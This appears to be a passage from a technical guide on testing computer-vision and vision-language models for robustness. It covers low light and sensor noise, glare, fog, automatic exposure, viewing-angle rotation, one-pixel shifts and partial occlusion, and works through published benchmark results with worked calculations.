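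Lambert's rule applies to red, green and blue separately. A white van that reflects 90% of each, facing a street lamp with strengths of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, reflects 0.90, 0.54 and 0.18. It would look the same as an orange van with those reflectances in white light. According to *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026), changes in sunlight and reflected light often cause systems to fail on the same objects at a different time of day. A colour test should include the lamps at the site, especially if the system has to report colours.

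### Photon noise, glare and fog

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

N / √N = √N

In the textbook chapter *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons has noise of 100 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, while a dark pixel that collects 100 photons has noise of 10 and a ratio of 10.

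Darkening a daylight picture in software is a weaker test than taking a real night picture, because it reduces the noise along with the signal. A pixel that collected 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and dividing its value by 100 leaves that ratio unchanged. A camera that really collected 100 photons would have a ratio of 10. Read noise from the sensor's electronics lowers the ratio further. If read noise has a standard deviation of r, the ratio for N photons is N / √(N + r²). With r = 5, it is 8.9 at 100 photons and 1.7 at 10 photons.

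Too much light causes a different kind of loss. Each pixel has a maximum count, and once the pixel reaches it (saturates), more light adds nothing. Suppose the maximum is 20,000 and glare would otherwise raise the counts for two parts of a number plate to 30,000 and 60,000. The camera records 20,000 for both, so the difference between them never reaches the model, and training cannot teach the model to read it from that exposure.

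Some saturation or loss of shadow detail is often unavoidable. According to the same chapter, a phone sensor can capture a brightness range of 10 to 12 stops. An outdoor scene with sun and shadow can exceed 20 stops. Each stop is a factor of two, so 12 stops is a ratio of about 4,000 to 1, and 20 stops is about a million to 1. In a glare test, it is useful to measure the share of the object's pixels at the maximum value.

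The effect of brighter light can also depend on the camera's position. *The Power of Light* (2026) tests a detector, YOLOv12, on parts such as a toy-like cabin and chassis in low, medium and high light. It reports mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector assigns the correct classes and draws accurate boxes. With a coaxial camera, going from medium to high light lowered the score by 10 to 16 points in three experiments. With an off-axis camera, the change ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3. Light reflecting straight back into the coaxial camera is a likely reason for the difference. Testers should therefore vary the brightness separately for each camera position.

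Fog and dust mix the object's light with a pale veil. If a share t of the object's light J gets through and the veil has brightness A, the camera receives

t × J + (1 − t) × A

With t = 0.2 and A = 0.8, a tyre of brightness 0.1 and a car door of brightness 0.6 appear as 0.66 and 0.76, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. At twice the distance, t falls to 0.04 and the difference to 0.02, so testers have to record how far away each object is in fog. Real photographs are particularly valuable here because Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores in artificial fog predicted scores in real fog poorly, and because glare and fog have both featured in crash investigations.

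### Automatic exposure

A camera may compensate for much of the change a tester makes to the light. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four robot-control models on a small arm that had to put a ball in a basket. Each model made ten attempts in normal light (about 519 lux) and ten in low light (about 45 lux). The arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light.

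These results are weak evidence that the models coped well with dim light, because the front camera's pictures were only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker. Both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, which is the most likely explanation, although Cowling did not repeat the trials with the exposure locked. There were also so few attempts that the results are compatible with a loss of 23 percentage points or a gain of 19.

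Testing with the camera's exposure locked shows how the model itself responds to darkness. Testing with automatic exposure shows how the camera and model perform together, which is what matters if the system will run with automatic exposure. Finding the cause of a failure requires both tests. Automatic exposure doesn't make a dark room equivalent to a bright one. If the camera only amplifies the weak signal, it amplifies the photon noise too.

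Other details of the photography can matter more than the light. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 pictures from an existing lighting benchmark and photographed them at five light levels. With automatic exposure, 12 model configurations averaged 54% accuracy when the prints were small and 86% when they were larger. Zooming in on the larger prints raised this to 88%. On the benchmark's own photographs of the same 20 pictures, the models averaged only 28%. With the small prints, choosing the best of 27 manual exposures in hindsight for each picture and model raised accuracy to 79%, so much of the loss came from the choice of exposure. Testers should match the object's size in the frame and record the camera's settings along with the lux reading.

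### Vision-language models in the dark

In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) simulated darkness, including sensor noise. They took 3,911 well-lit views of 52 scanned indoor scenes and used fixed rules to generate about 9,400 multiple-choice questions on topics such as the type of room or the colour of an object. A camera's processor normally adjusts colour and tone to turn raw sensor values into a viewable picture. The researchers reversed these steps to estimate the raw values, added photon noise, read noise, banding across rows and rounding error, and then converted the result back into a picture.

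The conversion multiplies the light values by 2^(−ΔEV), where ΔEV is the reduction in stops. The five levels, L1 to L5, reduce the light by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops, so L5 has 1/512 of the original light. Each level also has a noise-free version.

The simulation was checked against pairs of real photographs of indoor scenes, one taken in normal light and one in low light. Each normal picture was darkened and compared with the real low-light one. Adding the simulated noise reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between simulated and real noise from 14.8 to 3.3, where zero means identical distributions. The overall similarity of the pictures rose only slightly, from 0.757 to 0.785 on a scale where 1 means identical. All the pairs came from one type of camera, so the simulation may fit other cameras less well.

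Park and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. Every model's accuracy fell as the pictures got darker, and noise made the fall steeper. GPT-4o did best throughout. At L4 and L5, some models scored around 30–35%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. At L5, some did worse than GPT-4 did without seeing any picture. Brightening the pictures with enhancement software helped at L4 and L5 but hurt at L1 to L3.

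At L5, one 8-billion-parameter model missed 89% of the present objects it was asked about, but reported only 5% of the absent ones. Its accuracy would be about 53% on a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects. It also answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, when black was correct for 15%. For a safety system, missed objects matter most, so testers should report them separately from false alarms.

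In a second test, with open-ended questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% on the original pictures to 72.4% at L2 and 66.8% at L4. People's scores fell from 85.1% to 74.2% and then 50.7%. These results aren't good evidence that GPT-4o sees better than people in a dark room, because the people were looking at darkened pictures on a screen. At L4, a white surface has a value of about 24 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which looks nearly black to a person, but a model receives the exact numbers. In a real dark room, people's eyes also have time to adapt.

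### People by day and by night

In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler task of deciding whether a person is visible. They rendered one person in a desert, in a field or on a wharf, 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated fixed camera, with morning, noon, evening or midnight lighting. They tested 16 open vision-language models with at most 8 billion parameters, the small commercial model GPT-4o-mini and a conventional detector, YOLO11x.

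The table gives selected results in per cent, averaged over the three distances. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The F1 score for "yes" is 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of correct "yes" answers and E is the total number of errors. The score for "no" uses the same formula, with C as the number of correct "no" answers.

| Model | Day accuracy | Night accuracy | Night macro-F1 |
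|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| InternVL3-1B | 98.3 | 75.0 | 67.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.8 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.3 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0 | 86.3 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 64.3 | 58.1 |

Larger models did better on average, but not in every model family. At 23 metres, across all lighting conditions, the models with 6 to 8 billion parameters averaged 72% and the smaller ones 59%. The larger version of Qwen2.5-VL was far ahead of the smaller one, but InternVL3-1B beat the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 both by day and at night.

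The accuracy drops of 14 to 41 points in the table do not isolate the effect of darkness, because the mix of correct answers also changed. Every picture contains a person, and Yee and colleagues labelled only the night and night-vision pictures for whether the person could be made out. "Yes" therefore seems to be correct for every daytime picture. At night it is correct for about 80%, judging by one small model that answered "no" almost every time and scored 19%. A program that always answered "yes" would score 100% by day and about 80% at night, which is better than most of the models. Gemma-3-4B's high night accuracy seems to come largely from answering "yes", since its macro-F1 is only 52 and constant "yes" answers would give about 45.

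The night labels are imperfect too. People judged 2,000 pictures, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Its macro-F1 against the human judgements was about 84, so even a model that agreed perfectly with people might score only about 84 on these labels. The best night score was 71, which still shows a real weakness, though a smaller one than the raw scores suggest.

### Newer models under poor exposure

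DarkQA and SynDORBench mostly test small open models. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including two much stronger commercial ones, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. The models had to locate objects, reason about scenes and plan actions for robots. The table gives scores in per cent for pictures with four kinds of lighting problem.

| Model | Whole picture too bright | Part too bright | Whole picture too dark | Part too dark |
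|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.4 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 45.6 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5 | 71.3 | 60.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.5 | 57.7 | 38.4 | 45.6 |

All 16 models did best when only part of the picture was too bright, perhaps because the rest was still usable. But the scores are for difficult pictures and don't show how far accuracy dropped, and each column uses different pictures. Some tasks were also hard for reasons other than light. For example, part of the score for locating objects required a box that overlapped the correct one by 95%. Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens, which may have held back models that normally reason at length before answering.

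On the pictures tested with the same questions before and after editing, the Qwen3.6 models' accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, but the edits changed materials, viewpoint and the arrangement of objects as well as lighting. The InternVL3.5 models fell only from 10.0% to 9.9%, but they had so little accuracy to lose that this is weak evidence about their robustness. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 loses when lighting changes, and both have since had successors. Anyone planning to use a newer model will need to test it on matched pictures.

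### Why altering brightness alone does so little harm

These losses are larger than the 1.6-point drop that Saxena and colleagues measured for severe darkening. Noise explains part of the difference, because darkening a finished picture preserves its daylight signal-to-noise ratio. Qwen3-VL could also answer many of their questions without the picture, which limits how much darkening can lower its score.

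The degree of darkening also matters. In DarkQA, even noise-free darkening lowered accuracy considerably. At level L5, white falls to about 15 on the 0-to-255 scale, so rounding leaves an ordinary picture with at most 16 levels of brightness. Mild software darkening has no such effect. A model that fails when software dims its pictures slightly will probably fail at night, but passing that test is weak evidence that it will work at night.

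A team without enough night photographs can make a better simulation by measuring its own camera's noise. It needs a burst of raw frames of a motionless scene, taken at the sensor's night-time settings. For each pixel, the team calculates the mean and variance across the frames. Apart from very dark and saturated pixels, the points should lie close to a straight line:

variance = a × signal + b

The slope a gives the photon noise, and the intercept b gives the read noise. The team can darken raw daytime frames and add the noise this line predicts at each brightness. The simulated pictures will still have daytime shadows and no headlights, so the team needs at least some real night photographs to check them against.

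## Testing changes of viewing angle

Refitting a camera can make the same van appear tilted, seen from a different side, or shifted a few pixels to the left. An in-plane rotation turns the whole picture, so every visible part of the van stays visible. A rotation in depth turns the van relative to the camera, so some surfaces come into view and others disappear. A very small camera movement mainly shifts the van across the picture and hardly alters its appearance.

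A small rotation in depth can replace much of what the camera sees. For example, when a bus 2.5 metres wide and 12 metres long is seen from far away and turned θ degrees from head-on, its front takes up a width of 2.5 × cos θ metres in the camera's view and its side takes up 12 × sin θ. At 12 degrees, these widths are about equal, so about half of the visible bus was hidden in the head-on view. At 30 degrees, the side takes up 6.0 metres and the front only 2.2. Software can make an in-plane test by rotating existing photographs. A test in depth needs new photographs or a 3D model, because a head-on photograph has no pixels showing the side of the bus.

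For a small turn of the camera, the shift in pixels is

f × tan(angle)

where f is the lens's focal length measured in pixels. A picture 224 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees has an f of 194, so turning the camera by 0.3 degrees moves everything by one pixel. Wind could easily turn a camera on a pole by that much.

### Sweeping an object through its poses

The simplest in-depth test uses a turntable. The tester photographs each object every 15 degrees, which gives 24 pictures for a full turn, and plots the model's accuracy against angle. If the object turns under a fixed lamp, its shading changes too, and if the camera moves round the object instead, the background changes. Soft, even light and a plain background reduce these problems. Pictures of the same object from different angles are not independent, so the margin of error at each angle depends on the number of objects rather than the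 total number of pictures.

Without the plot, a tester could miss a failure that occurs at only a few angles. A model that is right 95% of the time at 21 of 24 angles and 30% of the time at the other three has an average accuracy of 87%.

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, carried out a sweep with real pictures. They used an existing collection that shows each object from many camera positions. If R is the matrix that describes the rotation between two camera positions, the angle between them is

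θ = arccos((trace(R) − 1) / 2)

where the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For each object, they kept the picture closest to 0, 15, 30 and so on up to 90 degrees. Seven image encoders then had to mark out the objects at each angle, using only the pictures at 0 degrees as examples. Lilova and colleagues divided each encoder's score by its own score at 0 degrees and defined a "breaking point" as a fall of at least 0.1 from one angle to the next. Only one encoder had one, at 30 degrees, but all seven lost the most in the first steps away from 0.

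That rule can miss a slow decline. An encoder that lost 0.09 at each of the six steps would end at 0.46 without reaching a breaking point. Zero degrees was the first picture of each object, whichever way the object was facing, so the curves can't show whether, say, rear views are harder than front views. A team testing its own system should measure angles from a fixed side of the object.

### Rotation in depth: the early tests

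Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against plain grey to search for failures. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 83% of the pictures when the objects were in ordinary poses. The researchers then chose each object's position and three rotation angles at random. For the median object, Inception-v3 correctly classified only 3.09% of these pictures. These low scores changed little between bright, medium and dark lighting.

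The 3.09% reflects distance as well as rotation, because many of the random positions were far from the camera, where an object looks small, and most of the correct answers came at short distances. In a second experiment, which separates these factors better, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network classified correctly and gave one rotation angle at a time a new random value. The network then failed on 69% to 83% of the pictures, depending on the axis. The smallest turn that caused a failure was typically 8 to 10 degrees, so a model that succeeds at two angles may still fail at an angle between them.

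Testers can also use a renderer to search for failures more efficiently than by chance. Alcorn and colleagues changed each pose parameter by a tiny amount in both directions, measured how the loss changed, and adjusted the pose to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. This produced that answer in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

Poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled AlexNet 99.9% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared weakness because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway. The same poses fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on different pictures, 75.5% of the time, which is better evidence that the problem was widespread. Retraining on failed poses helped with the 3D models used in retraining, but much less with new ones.

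*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested whether newer networks had overcome the problem. Abbas and Deny rendered 17 objects over three backgrounds, rotating each object about one axis at a time and making a picture about every two degrees, for a total of 27,540. They compared the accuracy of 38 networks on these pictures with their accuracy when the object was within 10 degrees of upright. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5 percentage points, with a range of 14.5 to 45.5.

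The networks trained on the largest datasets generally lost much less. The best, a version of the convolutional network EfficientNet, had trained on 300 million images. It had also trained on pictures that software had rotated and skewed. A network trained on 3.6 billion images did no better, and a smaller EfficientNet trained on the same 300 million did only about as well as many networks trained on far less data. Because the networks differed in more than the amount of data, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

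For most networks, rotation in depth was only slightly harder than in-plane rotation. The angle mattered more than the type of rotation, and accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees in depth. At that angle, a long object may point straight at the camera or show only its underside. The best EfficientNet was very accurate when the whole picture turned, as in its training, but less accurate when only the object turned against an upright background.

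Abbas and Deny also combined changes. Rotating objects about all three axes and changing their size as well produced drops of 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result:

accuracy with both changes ≈ accuracy with rotation × accuracy with resizing

If rotation and resizing cause errors independently, a network that is 80% accurate on rotated objects and 70% accurate on resized ones should be about 56% accurate on objects with both changes. This is a reasonable first estimate for a combination that nobody has tested.

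Losses were much smaller on real pictures. On about 10,000 pictures from videos that people filmed while walking round ordinary objects, accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on a set of mostly conventional photographs. Four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost nothing. People who walk round a chair rarely film it from below or upside down, so these pictures cover a narrower range of poses than the rendered ones. The smaller figure is the better guide for a shop camera that sees upright products from all sides, while the rendered test is closer to the task of a camera that has to recognise overturned vehicles.

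### People and networks on the same unusual poses

Unlike the tests above, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people as well as models. Both saw the same 147 pictures of 51 rendered objects without a background. Of these, 51 showed the objects upright, 51 showed them in unusual poses that the best EfficientNet had classified correctly, and 45 showed them in unusual poses that it had misclassified. Each observer chose between the right name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly, so guessing would score 50%.

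In the timed test, half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and a flickering checkerboard then replaced it to interrupt further processing. All 24 later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The five image-only networks were among the most robust in Abbas and Deny's study. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

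| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 with vision (preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
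| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With no time limit, rotation had no measurable effect on people's accuracy, while the image-only networks lost more than 30 percentage points. The choice of pictures exaggerates the networks' loss, because EfficientNet had misclassified 47% of the rotated pictures but fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. The networks scored 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly and 54.2% on those it had misclassified. Weighting these scores by the 14.5% failure rate gives about 76%, still far below people's 98.9%.

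Unlike the other models, the two Gemini models did almost as well on the pictures that EfficientNet had misclassified as on the rest. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may, like people, use the two names to re-examine the picture. But GPT-4o and Claude also had the names and did worse. Different training data may explain Gemini's results, but the experiment can't test that. Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong. All these models have since had successors, so the table is now mainly evidence that a model can recognise objects in unusual poses about as well as people do.

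The timing results show that people need more processing for rotated objects than for upright ones. Cutting the viewing time from 150 to 40 milliseconds lowered accuracy by 19 points on rotated objects and 8 on upright ones. This is the cleanest comparison because only the viewing time differed between the two groups. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 98.9% in the test without a time limit, but the extra time may not explain the whole rise, because people in that test could see the two names from the start and had already seen each picture once.

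The results don't show what people do with the time. They might mentally turn the object upright, but they might also just collect more detail from a noisy signal, or later stages of the visual system might send signals back to earlier ones. Eye movements and exchanges with other parts of the brain probably start too late to explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) gives reason for caution about all these explanations. In its task, people and networks saw two views of one object and one view of another, and had to pick the odd one out. A network trained on many views of the same scenes scored 83.0% on a scale where 0 is guessing, compared with 78.9% for people and 28.5% for the ordinary image encoder it was built on. This network runs through a fixed series of layers, yet the layer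 at which the right answer emerged predicted how long people took, so a longer response time doesn't prove mental rotation.

People given 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the image-only networks, but they failed on different pictures. To measure this, Ollikka and colleagues used

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent observers who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the pictures. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. Networks agreed with one another significantly more than with people. For example, all the networks took a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall shape. The similar scores are therefore no evidence that hurried people and networks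 recognise objects in the same way.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Shifting an image by one pixel can change a convolutional network's answer, even though its sliding filters would suggest otherwise. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) cut a square from each photograph, then moved the square by one pixel and cut it again. The answers of ResNet-50 and VGG16, another convolutional network, changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs, depending on the version. When Azulay and Weiss instead shrank the photograph, placed it in a black frame and moved it by one pixel, the answers changed for 11% to 29%. Photographs in large black frames are rare in training data, so the lower range is a better guide to how often answers would change with a real camera.

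The cause is subsampling, which means keeping only some of a filter's responses to save computation. Suppose a wheel is at position 2, and a filter responds with 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If the network keeps only the responses at even positions, they add up to 1. When the wheel moves to position 3, they add up to 0, so the later layers receive no signal from the wheel. A blurrier filter avoids this. If it responds with 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at positions 1, 2 and 3, the responses at even positions add up to 1 both before and after the wheel moves. In general, to avoid the problem, the network has to keep at least two samples per cycle of the finest detail in the responses.

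Deep networks subsample repeatedly. One that Azulay and Weiss tested ends up keeping only every 60th position in each direction, so its output is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 shifts of the picture. Training on shifted pictures helps mainly with pictures similar to those in the training set.

Newer models change their answers less often when the view shifts slightly, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a crop one pixel within a slightly larger photograph. For DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without labels, a random one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 2.4% of pictures, and at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed it for 6.6%. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the figures were 5.6% and 14.6%.

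Shifman and Weiss also used each encoder to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. Some one-pixel shift changed the result for 38% of pictures with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. The claim that a single pixel can fool modern models about 40% of the time comes from these figures. They matter for a system that matches a photograph to a catalogue of similar products, but they exaggerate the risk for one that only has to name the class. Among 1,300 similar candidates, two are often almost equally close to the original picture, so a tiny change can swap their order.

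Redesigned networks can remove most of the effect in a simpler test, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that its network kept 99.5% of its answers under these wraparound shifts, compared with 91.4% for the original design. However, real cameras do not produce such shifts. Shifman and Weiss could still fool another network designed for wraparound shifts on about one picture in ten, using a realistic one-pixel shift.

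Vision-language models can also change their answers when a picture moves slightly. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, although any single shift changed only 7% to 8% of answers. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found similar figures for a small version of Qwen3-VL, with 17% for at least one shift and 6% for a single shift. The shifts corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones about equally often, with 694 changes in one direction and 618 in the other. Accuracy therefore hardly changes, so a tester has to count changed answers to detect the problem. On video, such changes would make the system's output flicker from frame to frame.

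### Flips, stretches and resampling

Saxena and colleagues tested each model on 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three strengths, plus seven changes that are either on or off. On MMBench, the largest drops came from severe upsampling, which changes the picture's resolution, and severe elastic distortion, which warps it. The worst setting lowered the nine models' scores by 26 to 34 points. A vertical flip, which turns the picture upside down, lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at their highest strength.

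Saxena and colleagues express such a drop as a share of the points that the model gains from having the picture at all. That gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench, and a vertical flip removes about 22% of it, while severe upsampling removes about 66%.

Some of the loss from flipping may come from the test rather than the models. Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers the same, but a flip can change the right answer to a question about what is above or to the left of something. It also makes text unreadable. A fair test uses only questions whose answers the change doesn't affect, such as whether there is an elephant in the room. Neither a flip nor an elastic distortion imitates a camera that has moved round an object, so these results don't replace a test of rotation in depth.

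### Naming an object and judging its angle

A vision-language model may name a chair correctly from any side but be unable to tell how far the chair has turned. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge rotation, using turntable photographs of 73 products taken every 5 degrees. Given two photographs of the same product, 12 models correctly judged whether it had turned 87.8% of the time. They correctly judged whether the turn was small (under 60 degrees), medium or large (over 120 degrees) only 40.5% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people scored 88.9%. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, scored 97.9% on detecting a turn and 53.1% on judging its size.

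When Wang and colleagues asked three open models for the exact angle, 92% to 100% of the answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The models gave almost the same range of answers without the pictures, so much of this pattern comes from the models' language processing. The pictures still provided some usable information. Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to read the size of the turn from the numbers inside each model just before it answered. The classifier scored 17 to 19 points higher than the model's own answers, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

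Models are similarly weak at recognising in-plane rotation. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a picture was upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. GPT-4o was right on 99% of upright pictures and 93% of upside-down ones, but only 69% of those rotated by 90 degrees and 19% of those rotated by 270. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably tell 90 from 270 degrees either, while people were right on more than 97% of a set of 50 such pictures.

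GPT-4o, which both Ollikka and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested, was much better at naming rotated objects than at classifying turns. It named 84.8% of rotated objects correctly, when guessing would give 50%, and classified 42.0% of turns correctly, when guessing would give 33.3%. On a scale from guessing (0%) to perfect (100%), these scores are about 70% and 13%. The pictures and questions differed, so the exact gap means little, but its size is hard to explain by the pictures alone.

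A model that can name objects may still be poor at judging the viewing angle. *Lost in Space?* (2026) found that vision-language models often did worse than guessing when they had to work out how a camera had moved between two pictures. LoFTR, which matches points between pictures and doesn't name objects, scored 0.99 and 0.92 out of 1 on the two test collections. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) also found that open and commercial models had trouble matching objects between views. A team that needs both the name and the angle should test each separately, and may do better to use a geometric program for the angle.

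### When a robot's camera moves

A robot arm needs both, since it has to find the right object and reach the right place. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot-control models on simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup. They moved the main camera up to twice as far away, moved it round the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models.

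| Model | Original camera | Moved camera | Changed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 |

Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered success by 62 points on average, and changing the lighting lowered it by 30. Even a 10-degree turn of the camera shifts everything in the 60-degree picture described earlier by about 34 pixels. If the picture spans one metre of table, a model that has learned to link pixel positions directly to arm movements would reach about 15 centimetres to one side. Success also fell sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target object but not the camera, which is a sign of such learning. Adding objects to the table lowered success much less for several of the models.

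Fei and colleagues moved only the main camera, so the wrist camera's view of the object stayed familiar. The wrist camera made a large difference to OpenVLA-OFT, but this doesn't show that the model could handle the new viewpoint. Testers should move each camera separately.

After further training on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions, a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 92.8% of the time when the camera was moved, up from 55.6%. The training and test variations came from the same system, so this result is little evidence of how the model would perform from camera positions outside that range. *G³VLA* (2026) trained π0 on 16 camera positions and tested it on eight others, where it succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 86.1% from the training positions. Adding information about the scene's geometry raised these figures to 87.0% and 89.1%.

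Success in one such test doesn't mean that every robot will succeed. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) moved the camera round the robot from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 5, and a newer model, GR00T N1.7, succeeded in only 28.4% of attempts from unfamiliar camera positions. Each robot's acceptance test should therefore include moving its camera in steps small enough to show how far the mount can move before the arm starts to miss.

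## Testing partial occlusion

A car parked in front of a van hides part of the van and puts part of the car in its place. An occlusion test therefore has to control how much of the object is hidden, which parts are hidden, what the occluder (the thing in front) looks like, and whether the occluder was in the original scene or was added by software.

### What to hide and how

The usual measure of how much is hidden is

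occlusion rate = hidden pixels of the object / pixels the whole object would cover

If a van would cover 20,000 pixels and a parked car hides 6,000 of them, the occlusion rate is 30% and 14,000 pixels remain visible. At twice the distance, the van would cover 5,000 pixels, and the same rate would leave 3,500 visible. Testers should therefore keep the distance constant while they vary the rate. They should also report accuracy separately for each range of rates, because an overall average depends on how many pictures fall in each range.

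The occluders' positions in test images should match those at the site. Parked cars hide a van's wheels far more often than its roof, but a program that pastes occluders at random positions hides both about equally often.

Pasting gives the tester exact control over the occlusion rate and lets them compare the same picture with and without the occluder. But a pasted occluder casts no shadow, and it may float in mid-air or have unnatural edges. A tester can get most of the same control with a real obstacle by fixing the camera in place and photographing the object first alone and then with the obstacle in front.

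One level of the test should hide the object completely. If a model still names the object more often than chance, it must be using the background. Some models may have done this when LAION-C's stickers and shapes covered over 90% of the object.

### Grey patches and real objects

The simplest occluder is a plain grey patch. It removes evidence but adds little, whereas a real object can also add evidence for a wrong class. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, and a bus's wheels contribute 3 points to "bus" and its windscreen 2. If a grey patch covers the wheels, "bus" still has 2 points and "chair" has none. If a chair covers the wheels instead and its legs contribute 3 points to "chair", the network classifies the image as "chair" by 3 points to 2.

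If a chair hides part of the object and the model answers "chair", the answer isn't entirely wrong, since there is a chair in the picture. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing occluders that belong to none of the model's classes. These can still mislead the model, for example if a round clock adds evidence for "bicycle".

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, give a similar explanation and some indirect evidence for it. They added a recurrent memory, designed to restore incomplete patterns, to the convolutional network AlexNet. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when plain grey masks covered the objects, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% when real objects covered them. A remedy that works with plain masks may therefore fail with real objects.

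These scores don't show how much harder real objects are as occluders than plain masks, because the two tests used different pictures and the plain masks hid more. A direct comparison would use the same outline in the same place on each picture, filled once with grey and once with an object. The difference in accuracy would measure the effect of the occluder's appearance.

### Counting the possible cases

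If a tester divides an object into a 3 by 3 grid, each of the nine cells can be visible or hidden, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns. A 7 by 7 grid gives 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Occluders also vary in appearance, and testing each pattern with 100 different occluders brings even the 3 by 3 grid to about 51,000 cases.

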